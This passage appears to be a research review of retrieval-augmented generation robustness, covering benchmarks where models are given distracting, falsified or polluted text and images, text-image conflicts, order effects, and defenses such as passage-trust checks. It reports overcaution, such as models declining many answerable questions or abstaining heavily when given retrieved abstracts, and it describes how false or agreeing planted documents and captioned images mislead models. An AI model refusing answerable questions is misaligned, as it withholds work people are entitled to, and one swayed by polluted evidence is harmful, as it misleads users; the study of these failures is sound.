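In TRC Bench, strong models lost little when the researchers added seven irrelevant documents. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, found that much depends on the kind of irrelevant text. They took 11 existing datasets and ran each one as it was, then with an added distraction. In one condition this was a random document. In another it was a passage that a language model had written for that particular question, to resemble useful evidence without helping. Three of the datasets test RAG:

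| Model | Dataset | No distractor | Random document | On-topic distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | MultihopRAG | 84.0 | 81.0 | 33.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | MuSiQue | 87.3 | 85.0 | 37.4 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | SealQA | 65.6 | 65.1 | 64.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | MultihopRAG | 77.0 | 74.0 | 72.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | MuSiQue | 85.0 | 74.0 | 64.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | SealQA | 60.4 | 53.4 | 37.6 |

Random documents had almost no effect on Gemini-2.5-Pro, but on-topic distractors cut its MultihopRAG score by more than half. The open model gpt-oss-120b held up well on MultihopRAG but lost over a third of its score on SealQA, where Gemini's score barely changed. A good result on one dataset is therefore weak evidence of how a model will do on another. Google has since released several newer models, so the sizes of these drops may be out of date.

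Lee and colleagues also tried remedies. With on-topic distractors, changing the prompt raised the average score of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, only from 24.6 to 25.0. Training that rewarded the model for finding the useful parts of its input raised the average to 33.4, but on MultihopRAG it raised the score only from 29 to 32.

A passage written to distract may also contain falsehoods, so these results could mix the effects of distraction and falsehood. Yang, Ma and Du (2026), in *RAGStress*, varied the two separately. They turned multiple-choice exam questions into short reference articles that state the correct answer, then had a language model corrupt the articles in several ways. One version names a wrong option as the answer, and another replaces the content with on-topic filler. The table shows accuracy on 700 questions, averaged over three degrees of corruption.

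| Model | No retrieval | Correct articles | False answers | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 99.7% | 74.7% | 99.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1% | 100.0% | 29.9% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3% | 98.6% | 27.2% | 94.0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 scored four points lower with false articles than without retrieval, a far smaller loss than ChatGPT's on RGB. Qwen3-32B scored slightly higher than Claude without retrieval but lost 53 points with false articles, so a model that can answer correctly without retrieval can still be misled by a document that contradicts the answer.

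The filler results can't support Yang and colleagues' conclusion that filler is fairly harmless. Llama 3.1 8B answered 42% of the questions without retrieval and 94% with the filler articles. Articles without useful information could not have raised its score that much, so the answer must still have been in many of them. The results for false answers don't have this problem.

The false-answer condition is also a worst case, because the retriever had only false articles to return. In another condition, the system searched correct and corrupted articles together, and about 79% of what it retrieved was corrupted in some way. Claude scored 95.0% and Qwen 81.6%, so having some correct evidence among the results evidently helps a great deal.

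### Abstaining or answering from memory

When the passages don't contain the answer, current systems sometimes abstain and sometimes fall back on their parametric knowledge. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) gave a model three true but off-topic passages and an instruction to answer only from the context. The model abstained in all 147 runs. Without any passages, it correctly answered that Colin Kaepernick had played for the San Francisco 49ers, but when the retriever missed, it replied that it didn't have enough information. Overall, it was about six points more accurate without context than with ordinary retrieval, although the test without context necessarily used a different instruction.

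*DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) describes the opposite behavior in scientific question answering. Given noisy passages, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 answered mostly from what they had learned in training. GPT-5.5 was good at identifying the relevant documents, but the details in its answers usually came from elsewhere. TRC Bench's accountability task wouldn't detect this.

Models that reliably abstain when they should may also decline questions they could answer. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 noticed every contradiction between sources and correctly declined to answer, but it also declined 26% of the questions it had enough evidence to answer, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5 and 4.6% for Gemini-2.5-Pro.

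### QIMG-7: polluted text and polluted images

*Trust Before Fusion* (Eletter, Aijaz and Nakov, 2026) comes closest to repeating the false-document test with images. Its benchmark, QIMG-7, has 110 questions, such as "What can you tell me about the Palace of Versailles?", that call for an answer of several sentences. For each question, the system receives five text passages and one image with its caption.

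To pollute the text, a language model rewrites all five passages so that each stays plausible but gets at least two facts wrong. The image can be clean or polluted in one of seven ways:

- The image stays the same but gets a false caption.
- An image from a different question replaces it.
- An editing model changes the scene or the subject.
- A false statement appears on the image in authoritative lettering.
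- A small patch pushes an image encoder toward a false concept.
- Part of another image blends into it.
- The image takes on the visual style of another image.

Combining two text states with eight image states gives 16 conditions, so each method produces $110\times16=1{,}760$ answers. A model judge compares each answer with clean reference evidence and scores it 1 for support, 0.5 for partial support, 0.25 if the judge is uncertain, and 0 for no support. In the main experiment, GPT-4o mini both wrote and judged the answers. A human who checked 96 answers agreed with the judge on 81% of them, and six other judge models also ranked the best selection method above plain multimodal RAG.

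The design allows a direct comparison of three answers to the same question: one from memory, one from the retrieved text, and one from the text and image together.

| Method | Clean text | Polluted text | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 0.768 | 0.765 | 0.766 |
| Text | 0.920 | 0.430 | 0.675 |
| Text and image | 0.908 | 0.490 | 0.699 |
| Text check | 0.836 | 0.765 | 0.800 |
| Field-Selector | 0.881 | 0.751 | 0.816 |

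The last two methods choose among these answers, and the next part explains how. The balanced score is the average of the first two columns. For text and image together it is

$$\frac{0.908+0.490}{2}=0.699$$

The failure known from text RAG clearly recurs, at a similar size, when the system also has images. Polluted text lowers the score by 49 points without the images and by 42 points with them. This comparison is much fairer than most because the questions, passages and generator are the same. The images helped a little when the text was false, even though seven of the eight were polluted themselves, possibly because an image that didn't match the false text made the model rely more on its memory.

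Polluted images alone had very little effect. With clean text, the system scored 0.904 with a clean image and 0.908 on average with a polluted one. Eletter and colleagues made the same comparison for three methods that choose between answers, and polluted images changed scores by at most 2.6 points on average. Polluted text lowered scores by between 9.3 and 42.4 points.

The balanced score assumes that half of all questions meet polluted text, which would be a very bad knowledge base. If the share is $p$ instead, the expected score for text and image together is

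$$0.908(1-p)+0.490p$$

By this formula, retrieval is more accurate than memory as long as polluted text turns up for fewer than about 34% of questions. The Field-Selector outperforms plain retrieval when that share exceeds about 9%, and the text check does so above about 21%. Adding either one might therefore reduce accuracy for an operator with a carefully maintained knowledge base.

### A text defense that never sees the image

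The text check, which Eletter and colleagues call TextTrust, would work as a defense in text RAG without changes. A model reads the question and the five passages and labels the passages trustworthy, conflicting, weak or suspicious. If the label is trustworthy, the system gives the answer based on text, and otherwise it gives the answer from memory. On QIMG-7, the check rejected every set of polluted passages. It also rejected some clean sets, so with clean text it scored lower than text retrieval without the check.

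The Field-Selector uses more information: the text, the image's caption and other metadata, and all three candidate answers. A model rates each source's reliability and proposes which answer to use, and a fixed rule then selects the answer given from memory whenever the text looks unreliable. It costs $1.14 per thousand questions, about five times the text check's $0.23.

The extra information helped little overall. The Field-Selector's balanced score is 1.5 points higher than the text check's, but the 95% confidence interval (−0.6 to +3.6 points) includes zero, so the experiment doesn't settle which method is better overall. With clean text, the Field-Selector is ahead by 4.5 points, and the interval (1.5 to 8.0) excludes zero. Its advantage is that it discards less of the good evidence.

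Text defenses transfer to multimodal RAG only in a limited sense. An operator can run an existing text check on the text part of the evidence and avoid most of the damage from false passages, but neither this check nor the Field-Selector detects false images. The text check never uses images, so they can't mislead it, but it would also never answer a question that needs one. The Field-Selector could use the image but rarely did. It picked the answer based on text and image 6% of the time with clean text and never with polluted text. It also doesn't see the image's pixels, so a false statement printed on a photograph can reach it only through the candidate answer that repeats it.

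The choice of questions limits what can be concluded from the small effect of images. The questions come from text datasets, and clean passages usually answer them without an image, so a model that largely ignores images will do well and appear robust to polluted ones. QIMG-7 has no questions about charts or scanned pages, where a wrong bar or a changed figure would alter the answer directly. The pollution was also imperfect. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 56 polluted images and judged that between 73% and 82% conveyed a false fact.

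A misleading image can do harm when the retrieved text leaves a gap. In one example, the system was asked for a biography of William Post, and the retrieved passages were mostly about other things. The polluted image contained a printed claim that Post had invented the microwave oven, and the system repeated it. The Field-Selector rejected the claim and answered from memory, describing Post as a lottery winner and giving the wrong birth date, but the judge still gave this answer full marks.

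Falling back on memory works well on QIMG-7 because models have memorized a lot about palaces and famous people. Memory alone scores 0.959 on LongFact, the largest of QIMG-7's four sources. A model has no memory of a company's unpublished margins, so abstaining would be the sensible fallback for the analyst's question about Europe.

The polluted passages may also have been easier to detect than real misleading ones. A model rewrote each passage separately, so their errors will often contradict each other, and conflicting text was repeatedly the stated reason for the methods falling back. An attacker who inserts several false documents could make them agree.

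The Field-Selector's effect also depends on the model. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, polluted text reduced the score for text and image together from 0.845 to 0.287. The Field-Selector raised the polluted score to 0.607 but lowered the clean score to 0.611. With Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, the Field-Selector lowered the polluted score from 0.376 to 0.255. Eletter and colleagues ran the text check only with GPT-4o mini, so it is not known whether it would fail in the same way with other models. All four models they tested are small and fairly old, and a stronger model might judge evidence better or make more use of the image.

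### How much models gain from retrieved images

If models get little from images, false images can't do much damage. In *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Multi-Modal Contexts*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) measured how much text and images each contribute, using their benchmark M²RAG, which retrieves from a collection of both. They gave two open vision-language models the top five results in full, then without any image content, then without any text. The question-answering scores below measure word overlap with a reference answer, and the fact-checking scores are F1.

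| Model and task | No retrieval | Text only | Images only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V 2.6, question answering | 32.8 | 37.8 | 37.2 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2-VL, question answering | 39.1 | 41.1 | 43.3 | 42.4 |
| MiniCPM-V 2.6, fact checking | 41.1 | 53.3 | 42.5 | 52.7 |
| Qwen2-VL, fact checking | 34.2 | 43.2 | 33.5 | 41.6 |

For fact checking, nearly all the gain came from text, and adding images to the text slightly lowered both scores. This fits the weak effect of images on QIMG-7. For question answering, text and images were about equally useful, and Qwen2-VL did better with images alone than with text alone, so text isn't always more useful, even with the same model.

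The comparison puts images at a disadvantage in question answering. Removing all text also removes the captions, and without a caption it may be unclear whom a portrait shows. The text-only condition, however, keeps the captions of the images it removes. In one of the benchmark's examples, the question is which animal appears in a painting of John Campbell, the first Baron Cawdor. A system needs the caption to identify the painting and the picture to see that the animal is a dog.

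Liu and colleagues then trained both models on examples with retrieved text and images. Qwen2-VL's question-answering score rose from 42.4 to 62.5 with both text and images, and from 43.3 to 54.0 with images alone. The training may have taught the model to use evidence better. The model may also have learned the wording of the reference answers, which would raise a word-overlap score. If training does make models rely more on images, it could also make them easier to mislead with false ones, but QIMG-7 did not include models trained this way.

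### Questions that need both text and images

QIMG-7's questions rarely need an image, whereas *CrossModalQA* (Cai, Hong and colleagues, 2026) introduced a dataset of the same name with 1,863 written questions that require facts from both text and pictures. The system has to search 4,987 Wikipedia articles and 4,431 images. For example, to say what color cap the sitter wears in a certain museum's Renaissance portrait, it must use text to identify the portrait and then look at the picture. Other questions start from a visual description and end with a fact from an article, or require comparing several pictures.

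Cai and colleagues tested GPT-4o without retrieval, with three retrieval methods, and with exactly the right evidence. One method comes from M²RAG and returns articles and images. The other two are versions of mKG-RAG, which searches a graph of linked facts and images. Exact match credits an answer only if it includes every fact in the reference and no others, while F1 gives partial credit.

| Evidence given to GPT-4o | Exact match | F1 |
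|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 27.6 |
| M²RAG retrieval | 14.2 | 27.5 |
| mKG-RAG, searching images | 19.0 | 20.1 |
| mKG-RAG, searching text | 19.2 | 22.1 |
| The right articles | 49.8 | 54.2 |
| The right images | 50.2 | 54.7 |
| Both | 66.1 | 70.3 |

Every retrieval method did worse overall than GPT-4o without retrieval. For M²RAG this is clear only on exact match, because its F1 is nearly the same as GPT-4o's. Its answers probably contained more correct facts but also more wrong or unnecessary ones, which lower the exact-match score. On questions that require comparing several images, M²RAG's F1 was 33.2, well above the 23.9 for GPT-4o alone. The two mKG-RAG methods were at a disadvantage because the system's original retriever expects an image with each question, so Cai and colleagues had to adapt it.

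The last rows of the table show that retrieval helps when it supplies the right evidence, which raised exact match from 24.3 to 66.1. But the retrievers rarely found all of that evidence. M²RAG's top five results included at least one relevant item for 71% of the questions, but on average they covered only 32% of the items needed. A retriever that scores well on the first measure can still leave the generator with an incomplete chain of facts and several distractions. RGB's integration test showed a similar weakness in text RAG, where two noisy passages out of five lowered ChatGPT's score in English from 55% to 34%.

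Even correct evidence sometimes lowered a model's score. On questions that start from a visual description, pass through text and end with another picture, GPT-4o scored 74.7 with the right images and 70.1 with the right images and articles. Cai and colleagues suggest that the images reveal the answer early because they show what the model was supposed to identify for itself. That explains why images alone are enough, but not why adding articles lowered the score, since the model had the same images in both cases. The extra text may have distracted it.

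Cai and colleagues also blame distraction for the poor results of the three retrieval methods, but a text experiment suggests that models may also score worse because they fail to answer. *MuninAI* (2026) compared three models with and without a fixed set of five retrieved abstracts, and all three did worse with them. One of the models, Qwen3.6, abstained on 75% of the questions when it had the abstracts and on 23% when it didn't. It treated the abstracts as the only permitted source and stopped using what it had learned in training. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, ended its turn without a final answer on 162 of 199 questions. Exact match counts abstentions, empty replies and wrong answers all as failures. If GPT-4o was abstaining on CrossModalQA, a different instruction might recover much of the loss, whereas distraction would call for better retrieval.

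## Contradictions between text and images

False passages in QIMG-7 often overrode what a model had learned in training, but few of its questions needed an image, so it barely tested conflicts between images and text. Multimodal systems can face both kinds of conflict. *CoRe-MMRAG* (2025) gives an example of retrieved evidence contradicting what a model had learned. The model could correctly answer on its own that an aircraft first flew on December 20, 1957, but a noisy search result changed its answer to August 29, 1970. An image and a text would conflict if the analyst's chart showed European margins falling by three points while a press release reported a five-point fall.

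Researchers have studied conflicts between text and memory for years, and the datasets they built now serve for experiments with images.

### How text studies create a conflict

To see whether a model follows its documents or its memory, researchers need questions on which the two disagree. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) created such questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries with passages that answer them, by replacing the answer throughout each passage with another name. In one altered passage, the United States declares war on Taiwan in 1917, so a model that names Germany as the enemy is answering from memory instead of the passage. NQ-SWAP is a set of 4,746 questions of this type.

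Longpre and colleagues counted only questions that a model answered correctly with the original passage. They then measured how often it kept the original answer after the substitution:

$$M_R=\frac{p_o}{p_o+p_s}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of original answers and $p_s$ the share of substituted ones. On questions similar to the training data, this memorization ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as models grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. It was also higher in models trained with a poor retriever, probably because they had learned that the passage often lacks the answer. Adding substituted passages to the training data cut the ratio from 27.1% to 1.9% on test questions whose answers also appeared in training, and raised accuracy on questions with new answers from 32.9% to 40.0%.

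The language models' apparent stubbornness in these results was partly due to the passages. Replacing one name often leaves a text that contradicts itself, such as a statement that London, the capital of the USA, has the Washington Monument. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, built ConflictQA to avoid this. They first had a model answer each question without documents and write some background for its answer. ChatGPT then wrote a passage from scratch in support of a different answer. An entailment classifier checked that each passage supported its answer, and the researchers dropped any question on which the model changed its answer after reading its own background text.

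When the models were given two coherent passages that both contradicted their memory, GPT-4's memorization ratio fell to 8.9% and ChatGPT's to 3.7%. With one supporting and one opposing passage, GPT-4's ratio was 65%, and it was still 50% when opposing passages outnumbered supporting ones two to one. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but siding with memory isn't clearly a mistake when there is one passage on each side, since what a model learned in training is also evidence.

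The effect of order is harder to justify. Llama 2 7B had a ratio of 33% when the passage supporting its memory came first and 83% when it came last. Google's PaLM 2 also favored the later passage, ChatGPT slightly favored the earlier one, and order hardly affected GPT-4.

Both datasets rely on invented falsehoods, but many real conflicts involve no falsehood. *Who's Who* (2024) presents a dataset built from Wikipedia articles about people or things that share a name, so two passages can give different birth dates and both be true. ConflictQA is still in use because invented answers make it possible to tell which source a model used. *ConflictRAG* (2026), for example, tests methods for detecting and resolving conflicts on 2,000 ConflictQA questions.

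The two datasets apply different standards to a model that follows a passage. Longpre and colleagues wanted models to follow the passage, a property called faithfulness. In TRC Bench, following a false passage is a failure of factuality. The share of questions on which a model follows a passage therefore measures the passage's influence, not the quality of the answers.

### One passage in two forms

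*Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (Lee, Yoon and Kim, 2026) used both datasets to test whether a passage has more influence as text or as an image. It gave three proprietary models and ten open ones each passage either as text or as an image of black letters on a white background. Both versions contain the same words, so the test avoids the unequal information that complicates most comparisons between text RAG and multimodal RAG.

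Each model first answered every multiple-choice question five times without documents. The researchers kept a question only if all five answers agreed, and paired it with a passage supporting a different answer. The passage was false if the model's original answer was right and true if that answer was wrong, so a model that follows the passage is sometimes misled and sometimes corrected.

The model then answered in its own words three times with the passage in front of it. The *external-source following rate* (EFR) is the share of questions on which all three answers match the passage:

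$$\text{EFR}=\frac{\text{questions with three matching answers}}{\text{all questions kept for that model}}$$

Each model has one such rate for passages shown as images, $r_I$, and another for passages shown as text, $r_T$. The *image-over-text gap* compares them:

$$G=100\times\frac{r_I-r_T}{r_I+r_T}$$

A positive gap means that the image has more influence. If a model follows images on 50% of questions and text on 40%, the gap is $0.10/0.90\times100=11.1$. Rates of 5% and 4% give the same gap, although they differ by only one percentage point. The same effect appeared in a later experiment that gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text and an image with competing answers. The model followed the image on about 13% of questions and the text on about 9%, so a difference of 4.3 points became a gap of 19.4.

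The gap is therefore best read alongside the rates themselves. Lee, Yoon and Kim also report the plain difference between the two rates. Dividing this difference by the gap gives their sum, and the sum and difference give each rate. The table shows the results for six of the 13 models.

| Model | ConflictQA: text | Image | Gap | NQ-SWAP: text | Image | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21% | 53% | +42.86 | 34% | 55% | +22.63 |
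| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 41% | +15.29 | 32% | 34% | +3.80 |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 65% | +9.75 | 29% | 22% | −14.74 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 85% | 87% | +1.64 | 51% | 66% | +12.98 |
| InternVL3-38B | 88% | 88% | +0.46 | 60% | 71% | +8.53 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | 89% | 80% | −5.34 | 57% | 47% | −9.75 |

Claude followed a ConflictQA passage two and a half times as often when it was presented as an image rather than as text. With 1,198 questions, the margin of error on each rate is under three percentage points, so the difference isn't due to chance. GPT-4o favored images on ConflictQA and text on NQ-SWAP, so testing it on only one dataset would have given the wrong idea of its preference on the other.

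The open models' small gaps between text and images on ConflictQA are less reassuring than they look, because a model that accepts nearly every false document would also have a small gap. InternVL3-38B has almost no gap because it followed the passage 88% of the time in either form, which left little room for the medium to matter. On NQ-SWAP, where it followed passages less often, it followed images 11 points more often than text.

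Requiring all three answers to match can also exaggerate the differences. If each of Claude's answers followed the passage independently of the other two, rates of 53% and 21% would correspond to about 81% and 60% for a single answer. Repeated answers to the same question usually agree, so the difference for a single answer is probably between 21 and 32 points. Comparisons between models are also imprecise because each model kept its own set of questions, ranging from 589 to 4,049 questions on ConflictQA.

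### Reading the image and using it

Lee, Yoon and Kim tested whether three open models could read the pictures, since a model might follow an image less often if it can't read it. They asked the models to transcribe the pictures and compared the results with the original passages using ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. All three scored above 98 out of 100, so they can read the pictures but still use them differently from text. One of them, a LLaVA model, follows text far more often than images.

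Part of the difference seems to arise before the image reaches the language model, because vision-language models differ in how they resize images and cut them into pieces. When the researchers gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B images in LLaVA's format, a small overview plus square tiles, its gap on NQ-SWAP moved from +9.7 to −37.2, close to LLaVA's own gap of −34.9. Giving LLaVA images resized in Qwen's way changed its gap much less, to −30.9. The transcription check used each model's normal format, so the tiles may also have been harder for Qwen to read. Even so, the image format changed how much Qwen relied on its documents, and most operators would never think of it as a setting that affects factual answers.

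The page's appearance had a smaller effect, unless it highlighted the answer. Putting all the text in red or on a yellow background changed the gap only slightly, but coloring just the words that contained the answer, which isn't possible in plain text, changed it much more.

### The order of the evidence

In another experiment, each model received two false passages with different wrong answers, one as text and the other as an image. The model already had the correct answer in memory, so three answers competed. Lee, Yoon and Kim swapped which passage was the image and averaged the results, then repeated the test with the text and image in the opposite order. A model with a stable preference for one medium should favor that medium in both orders.

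Swapping the order of text and image changed which one the model preferred for 8 of 13 models on ConflictQA and 6 of 13 on NQ-SWAP. These counts are approximate. OmniVinci, an open model, counts as a reversal on NQ-SWAP although its gap only moved from +0.9 to −0.8. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same dataset with the image first, one of the paper's tables shows a preference for images and another shows a preference for text, so the count of six may be seven. GPT-4o's published gaps and differences on ConflictQA are also inconsistent with each other, although both change sign.

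Most of the reversals favor whichever item comes last (seven of the eight on ConflictQA and five of the six on NQ-SWAP), although Lee, Yoon and Kim call the preferred medium essentially arbitrary. We can separate this effect from a preference for a medium by taking the average of the two gaps, which measures how far a model leans toward images, and half the difference between them, which measures how far it leans toward the later item.

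| Model, on ConflictQA | Image first | Text first | Lean toward images | Lean toward later item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +79.4 | +84.6 | +82.0 | +2.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | +1.8 | +63.4 | +32.6 | +30.8 |
| InternVL3-38B | −21.3 | +84.9 | +31.8 | +53.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −69.0 | +73.8 | +2.4 | +71.4 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | −81.6 | −85.7 | −83.6 | −2.0 |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B has almost no preference between text and images here, but it strongly prefers the later item. Claude strongly prefers images and LLaVA strongly prefers text, and neither has much preference for a position. Despite its score of +82, Claude doesn't usually follow the picture, because in each order it followed neither source consistently on more than half of the questions.

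A similar order effect appears with text alone and with mixed evidence. In 2023, Llama 2 and PaLM 2 tended to favor the later of two text passages. *Who is in the Spotlight*, by Yao, Liu and colleagues, reports a related effect in multimodal RAG, where accuracy followed a U-shaped curve depending on the position of the evidence, whether that evidence was text, images or both.

It is less clear whether mixing media makes the effect larger. Lee, Yoon and Kim also tested pairs of passages in the same medium, and the gaps for those pairs stayed within about 20 points of zero. But they don't explain what an image-over-text gap means when both passages are text, so these results can't be compared directly with the others.

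Averages can hide order effects too. On NQ-SWAP, Claude favored images whether they came before or after the text, yet reversing the order changed which source it followed in 21% of cases. In a system that sorts results by relevance score, swapping two nearly tied items can therefore change the answer.

### When an image helps retrieval

Lee, Yoon and Kim took 170 queries from MS MARCO, a public collection of search questions, each paired with a passage that answers it. They gave models this passage alone, or placed it first, in the middle or last among nine distracting passages. The useful passage appeared as either text or an image, while the distractors were always text. They scored the answers with ROUGE-L.

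Models often make poor use of information in the middle of a long prompt. Presenting that information as an image reduced this problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 6.59 points higher when the useful passage in the middle was an image.

The one image among nine texts was always the useful passage, however, so it may have helped because it stood out. A real system doesn't know in advance which passage is useful. It could render its top-ranked result as an image, but then a retrieval mistake would draw attention to the wrong document. A test with all ten passages as page images, so that none stood out, would show whether the images themselves help.

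### Earlier reports that models favor text

Before this work, studies usually found that vision-language models favor text. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) described "blind faith in text" in *Words or Vision*, a study of ten models. They tested the models on ordinary photographs, documents, visual mathematics problems and screenshots of web pages. For the first three, GPT-4o wrote one short description that would lead to the right answer and another that would lead to a wrong one. For the web pages, the misleading text was a false brand name in the page's code, which phishing sites may insert to avoid detection.

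The researchers considered only cases in which a model gave one answer from the image alone and another from the text alone. They then showed it both and calculated the text preference ratio:

$$\text{TPR}=\frac{p_{\text{txt}}}{p_{\text{txt}}+p_{\text{img}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{txt}}$ and $p_{\text{img}}$ are the shares of answers that matched the text and the image, respectively. False descriptions lowered LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy on photographs from 79% to 29% and Qwen2-VL-7B's from 86% to 51%. But an earlier version of Claude Sonnet scored 67% without a description and 68% with a false one.

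When Lee, Yoon and Kim show a model both a text and an image, their gap $G$ can be converted to this ratio. The text preference, as a percentage, is $50-G/2$, so the two studies can share a scale. LLaVA-NeXT and LLaVA-v1.6 are the same family of models. The table shows how often each model's answer matched the text, with the figures from Lee, Yoon and Kim averaged over both orders.

| Model | Photographs (Deng) | Documents (Deng) | ConflictQA (Lee) | NQ-SWAP (Lee) |
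|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, 7B | 86% | 88% | 98% | 89% |
| LLaVA, 34B | 68% | 83% | 92% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 18% | 54% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet (earlier; 4.5) | 10% | 3% | 9% | 44% |

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, and the choice of models explains a good part of the contrast. LLaVA models favored text in both, and Claude models favored images, though only slightly on NQ-SWAP. "Blind faith in text" is a fairly good description of most of the older open models in the study by Deng and colleagues, but their results also included clear exceptions.

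The experiments also measure different things. A model has to interpret a photograph but only has to read a picture of a passage. Deng and colleagues asked about a particular image, such as the content of a photo or a value in a document, so the model usually had no learned answer that could conflict with it. Lee, Yoon and Kim asked about facts the model had learned, and in their main test gave it one source at a time. A model could follow images more often than text in that test and still favor text when it was given both.

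Descriptions written by GPT-4o were also easier to use than the images. GPT-4o answered 90% of the questions about photographs correctly from an accurate description alone, and 78% from the photograph alone. Some of the preference for text may therefore be a preference for the clearer source. However, the prompts warned that the text might contain errors, which should have reduced the preference for it.

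Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Modality Preference*, compared images and text using more evenly matched evidence. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 85% with the image alone. With only a text that contradicted the image, it gave the answer the text supported 88% of the time. Given both, it followed the image 47% of the time and the text 42%. Three other open models favored the text, following it about 55% of the time and the image 30% to 33%.

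They then blurred the images. At the strongest setting, Qwen3-VL-8B still answered 65% of questions correctly from the image alone, but when image and text conflicted, it followed the image in only 3% of cases and the text in 85%. Even a moderate blur, which lowered image-only accuracy by eight points, reduced how often the model followed the image in a conflict from 47% to 14%. This matters for scanned documents, because a model might read a slightly blurred chart well enough in a test without competing text, yet follow a press release almost every time it contradicts the chart, as in the failure that *The Cost of Context* examines.

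### Prompts and training

In Lee, Yoon and Kim's tests on ConflictQA, the effect of telling a model to consider both sources depended on the model. With the image first, the instruction reduced Qwen2.5-VL-7B's gap from −69 to −18 but raised GPT-5.4's from +2 to +71. Telling a model to focus on one medium was also unreliable. In the study by Deng and colleagues, changing the instruction from "focus on the text" to "focus on the image" lowered Qwen2-VL-7B's text preference only from 16.8% to 14.2%.

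Training did somewhat better. Lee, Yoon and Kim fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 2,620 examples of conflicts. Most paired a question from NQ-SWAP with a picture of its false passage and gave the true answer as the target. The rest were images with contradictory descriptions. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues did nearly the reverse for text, using substituted passages to teach models to follow the document. Such passages can therefore teach a model either to follow a document or to reject it, depending on which answer is the training target.

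| Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ConflictQA | Before | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Gap, image first | −69.0 | −67.1 |
| Gap, text first | +73.8 | +52.0 |
| False images followed, one source | 92.9% | 83.3% |
| True images followed, one source | 80.4% | 83.9% |

The model followed fewer false images without rejecting more true ones, so the training did more than make it ignore images. But it still followed 83% of the false ones, and the order effect remained large. Two other methods mostly pushed the model toward text. After preference training, which rewards one answer over another, the gap when the image came first went from −69 to −88. Adjusting the model's internal activations while it answered had a similar side effect.

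Deng and colleagues had better results with 1,000 training examples that mixed accurate, false and irrelevant text. LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy on photographs with false descriptions rose from 29% to 71%, while accuracy without descriptions fell by two points. Averaged over the three kinds of text, accuracy on other tasks rose by 26 points for recognizing brands from web pages, five points for documents and less than one point for visual mathematics.

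Pan and colleagues use as few as ten examples to find the attention heads (small components that control which parts of the input a model draws on) that most affect whether the model follows the image or the text. They then shift those heads toward a chosen medium while the model answers, without changing its weights, and report that this works in both directions. Choosing the medium may be easy when a chart from an audited report conflicts with a blog post. But a retrieved collection rarely has one medium that is always right, and an operator who always favored images would also favor a false statement printed on a photograph.

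### Charts, exam questions and abstention

A picture of a paragraph lacks most of what makes a chart hard to use. Catapang (2026), in *When Image and Text Disagree*, comes closer to the analyst's problem with CMC-Bench, the Cross-Modal Conflict Benchmark. It has 3,768 items based on ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, and MMMU, a set of college-level exam questions with images. Catapang tested four open vision-language models on conflicts over facts, dates, the identity of a person or thing, and level of detail. Each model faced four conditions:

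| Condition | Image | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Supports the right answer | Supports the right answer |
| Image correct | Supports the right answer | Contradicts it |
| Text correct | Wrong, or swapped for another image | Supports the right answer |
| Both wrong | Doesn't support the right answer | Doesn't support the right answer |

Accuracy was 17 to 46 percentage points lower when text and images disagreed than when they agreed. Models tended to favor either text or images instead of working out which was right, and those that favored text did especially badly when only the image was correct.

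This result is very different from that of QIMG-7, where polluted images hardly mattered, probably because models can't answer most chart questions from memory. Some of the loss in accuracy is unavoidable, since no method of choosing between two sources can recover the right answer when neither supports it. A model that abstains in that condition is behaving well, even though its accuracy is zero.

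Catapang counts abstentions separately from fabrications, which are answers that the evidence doesn't support. Qwen3-VL-4B abstained on 31.7% of conflicts, while Gemma-3n-E2B, a small Google model, fabricated answers on 51.9%. Combining the two in a single "hallucination" score would mean counting them as the same failure.

Suppose two systems each miss 40 of 100 questions with conflicting evidence. The first abstains on 32 and fabricates 8 answers, while the second abstains on 8 and fabricates 32. A score that combines abstentions and fabrications is 40% for both. But if a false figure does ten times as much harm as a missing one, the first system's failures do $32+8\times10=112$ units of harm and the second's do $8+32\times10=328$. After an abstention, the analyst opens page 47 and reads the chart, whereas a fabricated margin may go straight into a report.

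TRC Bench's factuality score has the opposite problem because it combines abstentions with correct answers. Reporting correct answers, abstentions and fabrications separately avoids both problems. Evaluations should also report these results for each condition, because an abstention means something different when a legible chart contains the answer than when both sources are wrong.

Abstention can be hard to interpret. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) tested models that take text, images and audio together. It replaced one or more of these inputs with unrelated material and offered abstention as one of five possible answers. Asking models to reason step by step brought most models' abstentions closer to human judgments, but it also made them more overconfident in the probabilities they gave their answers. The same prompt could therefore improve abstention while making confidence scores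 less useful to an operator who relies on a confidence threshold to decide which answers need human review.

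## Poisoned knowledge bases

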